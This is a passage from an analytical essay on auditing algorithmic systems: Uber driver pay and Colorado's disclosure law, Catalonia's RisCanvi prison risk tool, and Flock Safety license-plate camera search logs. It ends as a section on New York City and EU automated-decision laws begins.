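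Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown British drivers a weekly average of its take rate. Unlike the researchers, Uber deducts passenger discounts and third-party fees when it calculates its share. Suppose Uber prices a trip at £20, gives the passenger £4 off and pays the driver £14. By the researchers' method, Uber's share is £6 out of £20, or 30 percent, although it has only £2 left. Binns and colleagues argue that Uber chose to give the discount, so the full price is what it thought the trip was worth. Their method is a reasonable way to judge whether drivers get a fair share of the price, but it overstates what Uber keeps.

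The drivers in both studies were volunteers. The 258 in Britain came from about 100,000 Uber drivers, and people who join a group like Worker Info Exchange are more likely to have had trouble with the company. They were also younger, with 58 percent under 40, compared with 32 percent of drivers in London's private hire trade, though an earlier study using Uber's own records had found 52 percent. Their million and a half trips reflect the habits of only 258 people. Such a sample can prove that Uber sometimes takes more than half of a fare, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many of the country's drivers are worse off.

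### What Colorado's law requires

The Colorado union tried again in 2024, and the governor signed its bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024), that June. Since February 2025, rideshare companies have had to tell drivers a trip's pay, distance and approximate duration before they accept it. After the trip, the app must show the driver what the passenger paid and what the driver received, on a single screen and in larger type than anything else there. Passengers must see the same two amounts before the app asks them for a tip.

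The law also requires companies to tell deactivated drivers within 24 hours why they have lost access, let them challenge the decision, and normally reconsider it within 14 days. Drivers and passengers can sue over violations for $1,000 each, plus any actual losses and reasonable legal fees.

From August 1, 2026, companies must also report to the state twice a year. They must supply fares, driver pay, times and distances for up to one in every thousand trips, chosen by a sampling method the state designs. The state can publish this information after removing details that identify drivers and giving the company a chance to object. If companies comply, researchers could calculate take rates for all drivers in Colorado without relying on volunteers.

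Senate Bill 24-075 sets neither minimum pay nor a maximum take rate. It requires companies to disclose fares and pay, but not the algorithms that set them. The CWA, the national union to which Colorado Independent Drivers United belongs, nevertheless describes drivers visiting the Uber and Lyft offices in Denver to request the companies' algorithms "as required by state law". Staff referred them to an email address.

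### How much credit the audit deserves

Organizers told Calacci and colleagues that FairFare had helped them decide what to ask for and how to word the bill, and that they felt better prepared to negotiate with the companies. The organizers found extreme cases more useful than averages, especially trips on which Uber had kept 80 percent or more.

The evidence that the audit changed the law is thin. It comes from a 45-minute interview with two union officials, who had reason to please researchers they hoped to keep working with, and one of the researchers was also a part-time organizer for the union. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they can't trace any specific wording in the law to their data. Legislators also can't have seen the full results, because some of the trips took place after the governor signed the bill. The union had been campaigning for transparency before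 FairFare existed, but it had its first report in October 2023, in time for the negotiations, so the audit probably strengthened the existing campaign.

### Uber's challenge in court

Uber had taken part in the negotiations over the bill, but it sued about three weeks before the main disclosure rules took effect, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). It argued that forcing it to publish the figures violated its right to free speech. Riley's *Uber Says Colo. Pay Disclosure Law Infringes Free Speech* (2025) reports that Uber also claimed the figures would mislead the public about how much of each fare it keeps.

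This second argument has some merit, because the gap between the fare and the driver's pay can include taxes and other charges. But these charges appear small in FairFare's averages. Excluding the tip, the average passenger paid about $21.89 and the driver received $13.60. Uber's fees made up $7.44 of the $8.29 difference.

On January 31, 2025, a federal judge refused to block Colorado's driver pay disclosure law. He found that Uber had hurt its own case by waiting too long to object, according to Law360's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. Moss et al* (2025). Uber and the state's labor department settled that November. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that the court filing gave no details, so it is unclear whether the state made concessions over how companies must present the figures.

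Uber had meanwhile told drivers that the law would cost them money. According to Westword, a Denver newspaper, Uber announced that passengers could no longer tip during a trip and that drivers would lose four rewards. One of these let drivers with high acceptance rates choose which part of Denver to work in. Elliott Awatt, a driver and union member, replied that nothing in the law forbids such a reward. He appears to be right, because Uber could have offered it to every driver. The law probably does prevent Uber from reserving it for drivers who accept most trips, since companies may not limit drivers' choice of area as punishment for turning down trips.

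### Disclosure or a ban

British unions doubt that disclosure is enough. *The human price of dynamic pay*, a 2026 report by the TUC, the national federation of unions, calls on the government to end dynamic pay by 2029. The TUC argues that workers already know an algorithm sets their pay but have little power to do anything about it. If a driver refuses a bad offer, someone else will take it. A union also can't negotiate a pay rate if every job has its own price.

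The TUC relies heavily on the Oxford study but overstates its findings. It says Uber's take rate "increased substantially" and gives the median, but omits that the mean stayed the same. It also attributes the fall in pay to dynamic pricing, although Binns and colleagues say they can't establish that dynamic pricing caused it.

The report's other evidence comes from interviews with 11 workers. Mehmet, who has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, recently received £12.50 from a £25 fare. He used to go out to earn a set amount and now leaves it "to fate". The interviews show how unpredictable pay affects these workers' lives, but not how common their experiences are.

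The TUC's best argument is about bargaining, and it does not depend on any of these figures. Even so, a union could negotiate a minimum hourly wage or a limit on the company's share while prices continued to vary. It would need reliable data to do that, and the TUC also wants employers to give unions the data about their members that AI systems use to make decisions.

Waiting time may matter more to drivers' incomes than the take rate. In January 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that drivers for Addison Lee, another car service, were working whenever they were logged in to its app. The TUC reports that the law is still uncertain on whether drivers must be paid the minimum wage for waiting time. If companies had to pay drivers for waiting, they would have a reason not to recruit more than they need.

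### What an organization adds

In Brazil, officials could ignore individuals who sent in photographs of unfinished schools, but local watchdog groups could follow up. The drivers' organizations had similar advantages over individual drivers. Worker Info Exchange could pursue hundreds of data requests and complain when companies did not answer, which few drivers would have the time or money to do alone. The Colorado union already had a bill and a place in the negotiations, so it could use the results immediately.

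The union was less important for reaching large numbers of drivers. Some of its members were wary of sharing their data, even when organizers asked repeatedly. After a nonprofit news organization publicized FairFare, drivers across the country signed up, and by late November 2024 more than 500 had contributed over 800,000 trips. Three other unions had also become interested, but they wanted general wage data and had no particular law or campaign in mind.

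Colorado's law gives drivers' organizations a more secure role. The state will certify one group to help drivers with deactivations, and companies must fund it at up to seven cents a trip. Colorado Independent Drivers United has applied, describing itself in its *Driver Support Organization (DSO) Certification Application Form* as the state's first and only driver-led organization. The certified group can spend the companies' money only on educating drivers and helping with deactivations, so an audit of pay would need other funding.

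OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* argues that telling passengers the take rate, the share of the fare that Uber keeps, could help drivers win their support. When that share was fixed, drivers earned more whenever passengers paid more. Now a passenger can pay a high price while the driver gets little of it, which gives both a common complaint.

A union also wants an audit to reach particular conclusions. Calacci and colleagues found that when the data did not support the organizers' arguments, the organizers looked for data that matched their members' stories. An audit run with a union is more credible if the researchers publish results the union dislikes, as both teams did. Binns and colleagues also put their code and data online so others, including Uber, can check their work.

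## Catalonia's prison risk tool: an audit from outside

Since 2009, Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate how likely each prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner has only a handful of risk ratings and may not know about them, whereas Uber's drivers could pool records of more than a million trips. Eticas, the auditing group whose guide to community-led audits ranks methods by how much people can take part, published an audit of RisCanvi in 2024 without access to the prisons' own records.

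### How RisCanvi rates a prisoner

Antonio Andrés Pueyo's team at the University of Barcelona designed RisCanvi at the Catalan government's request. It now estimates five risks: violent reoffending, reoffending of any kind, violence in prison, self-harm, and breaking the terms of a sentence, for example while on leave. Prison staff, including psychologists and social educators, supply the information it uses, according to Galdon-Clavell and colleagues.

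The tool has two forms. The short one has 10 questions and rates each risk as high or low. A prisoner rated high for any risk gets the full form, which has 43 questions and adds a medium rating. People convicted of violent crimes go straight to the full form. Of the 43 answers, 20 can never change, such as the prisoner's age when he first broke the law, and 23 can, such as his education (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). Staff should repeat the assessment every six months but often leave longer gaps.

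The scoring can be very simple. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, shows how the short form rates the risk of violence in prison.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Serving a sentence, not awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | +3 |
| Behavior problems in prison | +3 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | +3 |
| Lack of money | +2 |

Five points make a prisoner high-risk. A convicted man with a history of violence and no money scores 2, which is low. If staff also recorded a drug problem, he would score 5. Experts chose these weights in 2010. For two of the five risks the tool assesses, general reoffending and breaking a sentence, it now uses weights that a statistical model learned from past cases.

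Eticas's founder, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, argued in El Periódico (2021), three years before her group's audit appeared, that RisCanvi may overestimate the danger posed by prisoners from disadvantaged groups and so help keep them in prison. The points it gives for lack of money help explain her objection.

Staff consider RisCanvi's ratings when they plan rehabilitation or propose a stricter or looser regime, and a judge deciding on parole usually receives a report that includes them, but the tool does not make the final decision. IRCAI's *RisCanvi* also lists temporary leave and transfers among the decisions the tool informs.

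### Interviews and a public data file

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that a justice department official, Jordi Camps, confirmed that nobody outside had audited the tool in its first eleven years, although Dribia mentions an external review in 2017. Eticas therefore had little earlier auditing to draw on. It worked with Irídia, an organization that defends prisoners' civil and political rights. Irídia helped choose the interviewees, gained their trust and helped conduct the interviews. The interviewees included prisoners, lawyers, prison psychologists and educators, and one of the "validators" who review the assessments.

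Galdon-Clavell and colleagues report that prisoners knew less about the system than anyone else. Prison workers did not know how it calculated a rating and did not feel able to contradict it. Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice* adds that staff change the result in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and treats this as a sign that humans have little control. The low rate may also mean that staff often agree with the rating, since their own answers to the questions help determine it. More intervention by staff would not necessarily help prisoners, because both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, as Singh and Castillo point out.

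For the statistical half of the audit, Eticas used records of about 3,600 people released in 2015. Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, reports that the team considered this the only publicly available data set. Eticas compared the records with RisCanvi's risk factors and the behaviors the tool is supposed to predict. It found what it called arbitrary correlations between risk factors and concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair.

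The data were a poor substitute for the prisons' own records. Dribia appears to have used the same file as Eticas, which a research center in the justice department had published. The file had 3,562 rows, but 855 people had no risk factors recorded, and nobody had answers from both forms. Dribia could fill many of these gaps from the prisons' database, which Eticas could not use.

### Were the ratings random?

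Eticas claims in a 2026 guide to community-led audits, announced in Eticas Foundation's *Latest News*, that RisCanvi gave statistically random outcomes for 7,713 prisoners. According to Desmarais, that is roughly how many people's cases the tool had affected as of 2022. But the audit's data covered fewer than half as many people, all of whom had left prison in 2015.

If the ratings were random, they would contain no information about who reoffends. Researchers often test this with a measure called AUC. Pick one person who reoffended and one who did not, both at random:

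AUC = P(the person who reoffended has the higher score)

A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. Dribia rebuilt RisCanvi's formulas and calculated the AUC for each risk.

| Risk | Short form | Full form |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Violence in prison | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Any reoffending | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Breaking a sentence | 0.57 | 0.64 |

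Only the short form's score for predicting whether a prisoner will break a sentence is close to random. It was useless in practice because it flagged none of the prisoners who later broke theirs. The scores for reoffending predict modestly but clearly better than chance. Carlos Castillo, who had studied the tool independently, told El País (2021) that its AUC was about 0.7 and that people given the same 43 answers did about as well.

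Eticas's claim looks stronger when judged by the final ratings. Singh and Castillo tested the tool on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent returned to prison for a new crime within five years. It missed 84 percent of those who reoffended and wrongly flagged 5 percent of those who did not. It was right about 71.5 percent of people, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 71 percent. The average of the share of reoffenders it flagged and the share of other people it did not flag is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

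Even so, RisCanvi's ratings are not random. Of 1,000 people like these, about 290 would reoffend. The tool would flag about 46 of them, along with 37 of the other 710, so 55 percent of the people it flagged would reoffend, compared with 29 percent overall. RisCanvi is still a weak predictor, and Eticas was right to question it. Eticas had set a more modest standard for its work when it told Computer Weekly that such audits raise concerns without having all the information.

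Eticas also has an interest in the method's success. The foundation promotes community-led audits, and Galdon Clavell runs a related company that sells AI audits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, 2026) offers the framework for such audits freely but leaves the calibration to practitioners. The other evaluators are not entirely disinterested either. Dribia recommended replacing RisCanvi with a type of model it had trained itself, and Castillo has published with the tool's designer, including in Portela, Castillo and colleagues' study of human oversight. But Dribia and Castillo published figures unfavourable to RisCanvi, and their estimates broadly agree.

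### The official response

The justice department did not reply to Desmarais before her article appeared. Andrés Pueyo did, arguing that RisCanvi reduces mistakes about whom to release and that it had changed substantially since 2015. He is partly right about the changes. The formula for general reoffending dates from 2017, but the one for violent reoffending still has its 2010 weights and 2011 cut-offs. Dribia also ran the current formulas on the people released in 2015, so an old version can't explain the modest results it found.

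The department's own auditors criticized the software for having no documentation and for relying on one particular consultant at an outside supplier to make changes. On the short form, the cut-off for the risk of breaking a sentence was 0.97 in the code but 3.20 in the documentation. Interviews with prisoners would not have uncovered this discrepancy. Dribia recommended publishing the code and anonymized data, and reporting on accuracy and bias at least twice a year.

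Getting documents from the department could still require a complaint. GAIP (2024), a decision by Catalonia's transparency commission, records that the department released a report on RisCanvi only after the person who had requested it complained.

In February 2025 the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) reported that the government planned to update the algorithm that year. The article also describes a study of prison violence, which found that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. A better formula would not have helped in those cases. In June 2026 Singh and Castillo still described the existing model as the one in use. Nothing published so far links any change to Eticas's audit, and Dribia had finished its own report five months before Eticas published.

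A more accurate tool could also be worse for prisoners. The table shows how the current tool and two alternatives performed on the people released in 2019.

| Model | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 84% | 5% |
| The type of model Dribia recommended | 12% | 47% |
| Singh and Castillo's proposal | 31% | 28% |

These figures depend on each model's cut-off. Dribia calculates that its model could catch 10 to 20 percentage points more of those who reoffend without wrongly flagging more people than RisCanvi does. As in Amsterdam, choosing between the two kinds of error is a value judgment, and here prisoners and victims of crime may well disagree.

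### Why no prisoner could find an unfair error rate

If RisCanvi flags a man as high-risk and he never breaks the law again after his release, that does not show the tool was wrong. A tool that estimates risk will always flag some people who do not reoffend, and in the example above they were 45 percent of those flagged.

To show that the tool is unfair to people like him, he would have to compare groups. Suppose that among prisoners who will not reoffend, it wrongly flags 15 percent of those under 30 and 10 percent of those over 30. If 20 such prisoners from each group compared ratings, they would find on average three wrong flags among the younger prisoners and two among the older ones. But about four times in ten, the older group would have at least as many wrong flags as the younger, just by chance.

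An auditor who wants to find a gap like this first decides how much error to accept. By convention, she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists, called 80 percent power, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap if there is none. The number of people she needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The two rates of wrong flags, p₁ and p₂, are 0.15 and 0.10. The result is about 680, and a slightly more exact formula gives 686, so she should plan for about 690 in each group.

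All 690 must be people who did not reoffend, since otherwise she can't tell which flags were wrong. Finding out who reoffended takes years of follow-up and access to court and prison records. For some decisions she can never find out, because a prisoner who is refused leave has no chance to show that he would have come back.

Even complete records may include too few people from a small group for an audit. Only 655 women left Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, and 47 percent of them reoffended, so about 350 did not. An auditor who compares them with a much larger number of men needs fewer women, but still about 400 if women are the group with the 15 percent rate. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* had the same problem with data on young offenders in Catalonia.

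That 2023 article started with 4,652 cases, but once the researchers divided their test cases into groups, the results for the smaller groups were too uncertain to judge fairness reliably. Eticas Foundation itself wrote in an earlier post that judging RisCanvi's unfair effects would take a much bigger sample.

An engineer in Java could find missing rock by digging in a single road, but an unequal error rate shows up only across many cases, so examining one prisoner's case can't reveal it. The tools that let non-experts test a search engine or chatbot don't help either, because prisoners have no way to query RisCanvi.

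Even with good records, people can disagree about whether a tool discriminates. Dribia concluded that the full form had no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality. Yet its own figures show that for general reoffending, the form wrongly flagged Spaniards about 1.8 times as often as foreigners. On this measure, a foreign prisoner who suspected that the form was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners would have been mistaken. Dribia did not count the gap as discrimination because it was looking for harm to historically disadvantaged groups. Singh and Castillo cite the same audit as evidence of a significant gap between nationals and foreigners.

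### Requesting rides from Roma neighborhoods

Another audit in Eticas's 2026 guide needed much less. It examined ride-hailing in Roma neighborhoods in Spain and found the service unavailable 27 percent of the time. Many Roma live in informal settlements that official records leave out, so Eticas used location data from Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years. An auditor with a list of locations can request rides there and in other neighborhoods and see within minutes whether a car is available, without needing anything from the company.

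The 27 percent means little without a comparison. Suppose the service was unavailable 17 percent of the time elsewhere. By the same calculation as before, about 270 requests from each kind of neighborhood would be enough to detect the difference. The auditor would need to spread the requests over many places and times, because two requests from the same street on the same evening will usually succeed or fail together. She should also include other neighborhoods on the edge of a city, where cars may be scarce regardless of who lives there.

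This kind of test can show that residents get worse service, which is useful in itself, but not whether the cause is the software, drivers who avoid the area, or distance from the center.

### How far affected people led

"Community-led" overstates the community's role in both audits. Irídia, which helped shape the RisCanvi audit's method, is a rights organization, and the prisoners themselves only gave interviews. The statistical half used official data and needed nothing from them. In the ride-hailing audit, a Roma organization contributed more by supplying information that the measurement depended on, but this does not mean that residents chose the questions or judged the results.

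There are good reasons for organizations to stand in for individuals. Prisoners can't easily attend planning meetings, and they may not want to criticize a tool in front of the staff who assess them. Someone could also use a map of Roma settlements to harm the residents, so it makes sense for an organization they trust to control who sees it.

The interviews were the more convincing half of the RisCanvi audit, because prisoners know best whether anyone has told them about their ratings. The department could fix the failure to tell them without changing the algorithm, by giving each prisoner his ratings and the answers behind them. He still couldn't tell whether the tool was unfair to people like him, but he could spot a false record of a drug problem, which would be enough to move the man in the first example from low risk to high.

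## License-plate cameras: residents, search logs and city contracts

Catalan prisoners can't query RisCanvi or find out how it rated anyone else. American drivers can't access the software that reads their license plates either, but in many places they can request records of how police have used it. Since 2025, residents and journalists have used these records to check the cameras of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February 2026.

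### What the cameras record

Flock's cameras photograph the back of each passing car. The software reads the plate and catalogs the car's make, model, color, bumper stickers and scratches, according to KERA News' *A look at Flock police cameras in Denton* (2026). It alerts police when a plate matches a "hot list" of, for example, stolen cars or missing people. Officers can also search the stored images to see where a car has been.

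These searches can reach far beyond one city. A department can choose which other agencies may search its cameras, or join Flock's "national lookup". The Texas Tribune (2026) found from state police records that some searches covered more than 7,000 camera networks.

Accounts differ on who owns the images. KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Flock does. The City of Round Rock, near Austin, tells residents that its police possess the data and that the system deletes it after 30 days. Contracts don't always settle the matter. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* warned that unclear contract wording might let Flock keep some data beyond the city's seven-day limit and share it with outside police. Drivers are probably affected more by who can search the images than by who owns them.

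### What a search log shows

Each search leaves an entry in a log. In Denton, Texas, officers must supply a case number, the type of offense and a reason, so the department can check searches against its cases. A search that covers many cities appears in the logs of all of them, so one town's records can reveal searches by police across the country.

404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. Officers elsewhere had given reasons for searching such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. The journalists found more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local police.

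Other records showed similar searches. The ACLU of Colorado, a civil-liberties group, reported more than 1,400 searches of Denver's data for ICE since June 2024, based on heavily redacted logs. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, found that at least eight agencies in Washington state shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that logs from Ball State University in Indiana showed immigration searches continuing in January 2026.

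These counts depend on the reasons officers enter for their searches. An officer who runs a search as a favor to ICE can write "investigation", and an entry marked "immigration" may concern an ordinary crime. The Barbed Wire's *Cities halt license plate readers* reports that in Austin 10 to 20 percent of searches lacked a clear reason or case number, which broke the city's rules. The logs prove that police made immigration searches, but they don't reliably show how many.

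In December 2025 Flock also told police that network logs would no longer include officers' names or the plates they had searched for, according to 404 Media. Flock said this would protect officers and active investigations. The concern was reasonable, because a website let anyone, including a suspect, check whether police had searched for a particular plate. But the change also hid repeated searches for the same plate by one officer, which are the best evidence that an officer is using the system to stalk someone, as some have. Flock could have replaced each name and plate with a code, which would have kept such patterns visible.

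| Question | Can a search log answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which agencies searched the city's cameras? | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Why did they search? | Only if officers gave honest and specific reasons |
| Did an officer track someone he knew? | Perhaps, if the log identifies officers and plates |
| How often does the software misread a plate? | No |

### One request in Pflugerville

Pflugerville, a Texas city of about 68,000 people, had used Flock's cameras since 2020. Its contract ended on July 31, 2026, but the 28 cameras stayed on while the city negotiated a two-year extension. Officials had told residents that nationwide sharing was off.

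Sam Aly, a resident, requested the search records under the Texas Public Information Act. Between February 16 and August 15, the period the records covered, the city's police searched the cameras 5,078 times and 459 outside agencies searched them 1,597,918 times, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026). The city says it had authorized only 83 agencies, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*.

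The total of 1.6 million searches is less alarming than it sounds. It comes to about 19 per agency per day, it includes searches by authorized agencies, and most were probably broad searches that happened to include Pflugerville. The number of agencies is more troubling, because at least 376 of them had no permission to search.

Council member Jonathan Coffman said staff had found the system correctly set to block statewide and national sharing. A city spokesperson said Flock had recently disclosed that a bug had let Pflugerville's records appear in national searches. Flock's monthly reports to the police had shown only searches by the city's own officers and authorized agencies, so the police would have learned less from all of those reports than Aly did from one request.

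The city manager had the cameras covered, and more than 150 people wrote to the council asking it to end the contract. On August 25, ten days after the last search in Aly's records, the council voted unanimously against a new lease. The lease would have cost $87,500 a year, according to Community Impact's *Pflugerville City Council votes to end Flock Safety contract*. In FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*, Police Chief Willie Richards calls the technology valuable but says his department had lost confidence in Flock's ability to meet its privacy standards.

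Police in Mountain View, California, took more than a year to find a similar problem themselves. A statewide search setting had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). More than 250 California agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorized searches. The police had been checking outside access at random intervals and found no violations, according to Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026). They discovered the searches only when they ran a different check, a "network" audit. The police chief turned the cameras off on February 2, 2026, and the council ended the contract on February 24.

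Residents can make the same mistake as Mountain View's police. *How to Request Audit Logs*, an activists' guide from Have I Been Flocked?, explains that Flock has three kinds of log with different levels of detail, so a request for "the audit log" may produce the wrong one. A request may also produce no records for months. In Conroe, Texas, the city took residents' payment for records and then asked the state attorney general whether it had to release some of them, according to ABC13's *Conroe residents say city is stonewalling their requests for information* (2026).

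### What police say the cameras achieve

AP's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026) reports that police credit the cameras with finding missing people and tracking suspects in violent crimes. Austin gave up its own cameras in 2025, but in 2026 Flock cameras in the nearby city of Manor helped Austin police find three people suspected of a shooting spree.

According to Austin's audit of its earlier program, the cameras made 75 million scans from March to December 2024, which led to 165 arrests, 133 prosecutions and one missing person found. There was about one arrest for every 450,000 scans. The police department reported nearly 230 arrests and 250 recovered vehicles by March 2025 and said the program had caused no unjustified traffic stops, according to Community Impact's *75M license plates scanned under rebooted Austin police program* (2025).

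The cameras can be useful even with a low arrest rate, since scanning a car costs the police almost nothing. But the totals don't show how many of these people the police would have caught without the cameras. To find that out, someone would have to compare similar areas with and without cameras, as the development trials did with clinics.

Police chiefs have weighed these benefits differently. Manor's chief, Ryan Phipps, ended his program because he valued residents' trust more than the cameras. Round Rock's chief, Allen Banks, told KUT News that he had no plans to stop unless the city council told him to. His department shares data with 1,453 agencies, more than half of them outside Texas. Round Rock's police allow sharing on this scale, which was a scandal in Pflugerville because that city had promised to prevent it.

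### How many cities have left

The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that is suing over plate readers in two cities, lists 284 local governments that canceled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched vendors. It gives a source for each entry, but it appears to count Newburgh, New York, twice. TechSpot reports that Secure Justice, another group opposed to surveillance, counted 214 places that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026.

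There is no comparable count of renewals, but Flock had more than 5,000 police customers, so most have evidently stayed. Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that Dunwoody, Georgia, was still using the cameras in mid-2026, and KLIF's *Texas Flock Revolt* (2026) reports that Conroe was still paying for 51. But the cancellations continued into November, when San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, a campaign against the cameras.

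Residents who checked logs didn't cause all of these cancellations. Hewitt, Texas, canceled because it had lost state funding, and Panama City, Florida, canceled because the state had ordered cameras removed from state land along roads. Officials in Rowan County, North Carolina, wanted to spend the money on something else. Many other places cited residents' concerns or misuse elsewhere, so records from one town may have influenced councils that had never checked their own. Cancellations can also encourage more cancellations. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, called the system "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

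Flock at first played down the cancellations. NBC News reported in November 2025 that eight cities had paused or canceled their contracts since the summer. A Flock spokesperson replied that cancellations were a small percentage of the 800 contracts the company had signed that year, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). CBS News' *Flock CEO apologizes for cases where surveillance technology was abused* (2026) reports that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, apologized in August 2026 for abuses by police officers. He also announced that by January 1 all police customers would have to use a tool that detects abnormal searches and locks the officer out until the department has reviewed them.

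That tool could catch an officer who keeps looking up an ex-partner. It is less likely to catch a fault in Flock's own sharing controls, and the department would still be investigating itself. In October Langley said Flock had never dropped a customer over abuse but would drop one that knowingly broke the law (Constantin, 2026, *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*).

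### Reviewing cameras before the city buys them

Most of these cities debated the risks after the cameras were running. Oakland, California, requires a public review first. Its surveillance ordinance sends police proposals to the Privacy Advisory Commission and then to the city council. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union noted in *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* that Davis, Berkeley and Santa Clara County had acted earlier.

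The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission only makes recommendations, although Ozer described the ordinance as requiring its "approval". According to a motion in its minutes (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026), it has to judge whether a technology's benefits to the community outweigh its costs and whether civil liberties are safe.

In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a police plan to continue and expand the Flock system, according to Piedmont Exedra. Two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, soon resigned, citing a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reports. Hofer, a former chair of the commission, also sued the city over the police department's handling of the data. In November a council committee split 2–2. But the full council voted 7–1 in December to approve a two-year, $2 million contract, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves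 $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025).

Like Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients, the commission had no veto, but the city council attached conditions to the plan when it approved it. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* reports that these include a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits and a new call for bids within 18 months. Residents and some council members had also objected to the plan, so the commission's influence on the conditions is uncertain. The audits could be valuable if the city publishes the results, because residents would then no longer depend on records requests.

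Other cities have tightened their rules after a dispute. El Paso's council shut down its 150 cameras in September 2026 and barred officials from installing more without its approval. Pflugerville is considering a policy that would require the council to vote on high-risk systems and the city to publish information about them. Such rules give the decision to elected officials. Oakland's ordinance also requires a separate commission to review proposals before officials vote.

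### Canceling a system nobody has inspected

Search logs show how police use the cameras, but not how accurately the software reads plates. Joel Feder (2026), in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*, writes that four police cars boxed him in after Flock's cameras wrongly flagged him. A driver in that position knows something went wrong, but a search log wouldn't show whether the software misread the plate, the hot list was out of date, or an officer made a mistake. The Institute for Justice keeps a separate database of police misuse of plate readers, which includes wrongful stops and detentions.

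As with welfare fraud in Amsterdam, even an accurate system can produce many false alerts when few cars are on a hot list. Suppose one in 10,000 passing cars is on the list, and the software catches all of them but also mistakes one in 20,000 other cars for a listed one. Round Rock's cameras counted about 676,000 vehicles in a month. At those rates, about 68 would produce a correct alert and 34 a false one, so a third of the alerts would be wrong.

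To measure the software's error rate, an auditor would need a random sample of photographs and the plate numbers the software read from them. People without technical training could compare the two by eye. But releasing the photographs would reveal where people had driven, so a city auditor would be better placed to run the test than a resident with a records request.

Feder's city, Plymouth, canceled its contract without waiting for such a test. Pflugerville's council didn't need to examine Flock's code either. It had evidence that the system did not operate as the city had instructed, and it could refuse to pay. A council that can cancel a contract has leverage even without technical knowledge. It doesn't have to prove why a system failed, and the vendor has to persuade it that the system is safe to keep.

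Cancellation works less well for getting a fault fixed, since the same software stays in use elsewhere. It also may not remove the cameras. Feder (2026) reports in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month after Plymouth canceled, the police chief had unplugged Flock's equipment, but the company still hadn't said when it would take it down. Austin ended its contract in 2025, but state police still run cameras along state roads there, and shopping malls have their own. Mackenzie Rhine of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped persuade Austin's council to limit Flock. She expects another company with better public relations to take Flock's place, and wants the Texas legislature to set rules for every plate reader in the state.

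## Two laws on automated decisions: New York City and the European Union

Pflugerville's council could drop its license-plate cameras because the city was paying for them. Job applicants don't pay for the software that screens them, and they can't cancel an employer's contract for it. New York City and the European Union have passed laws that could give people in this position some of the access and leverage they lack. New York's law covers much less than the EU's, but it took effect in July 2023, so researchers and auditors have been able to study how it works.

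### What New York requires of employers

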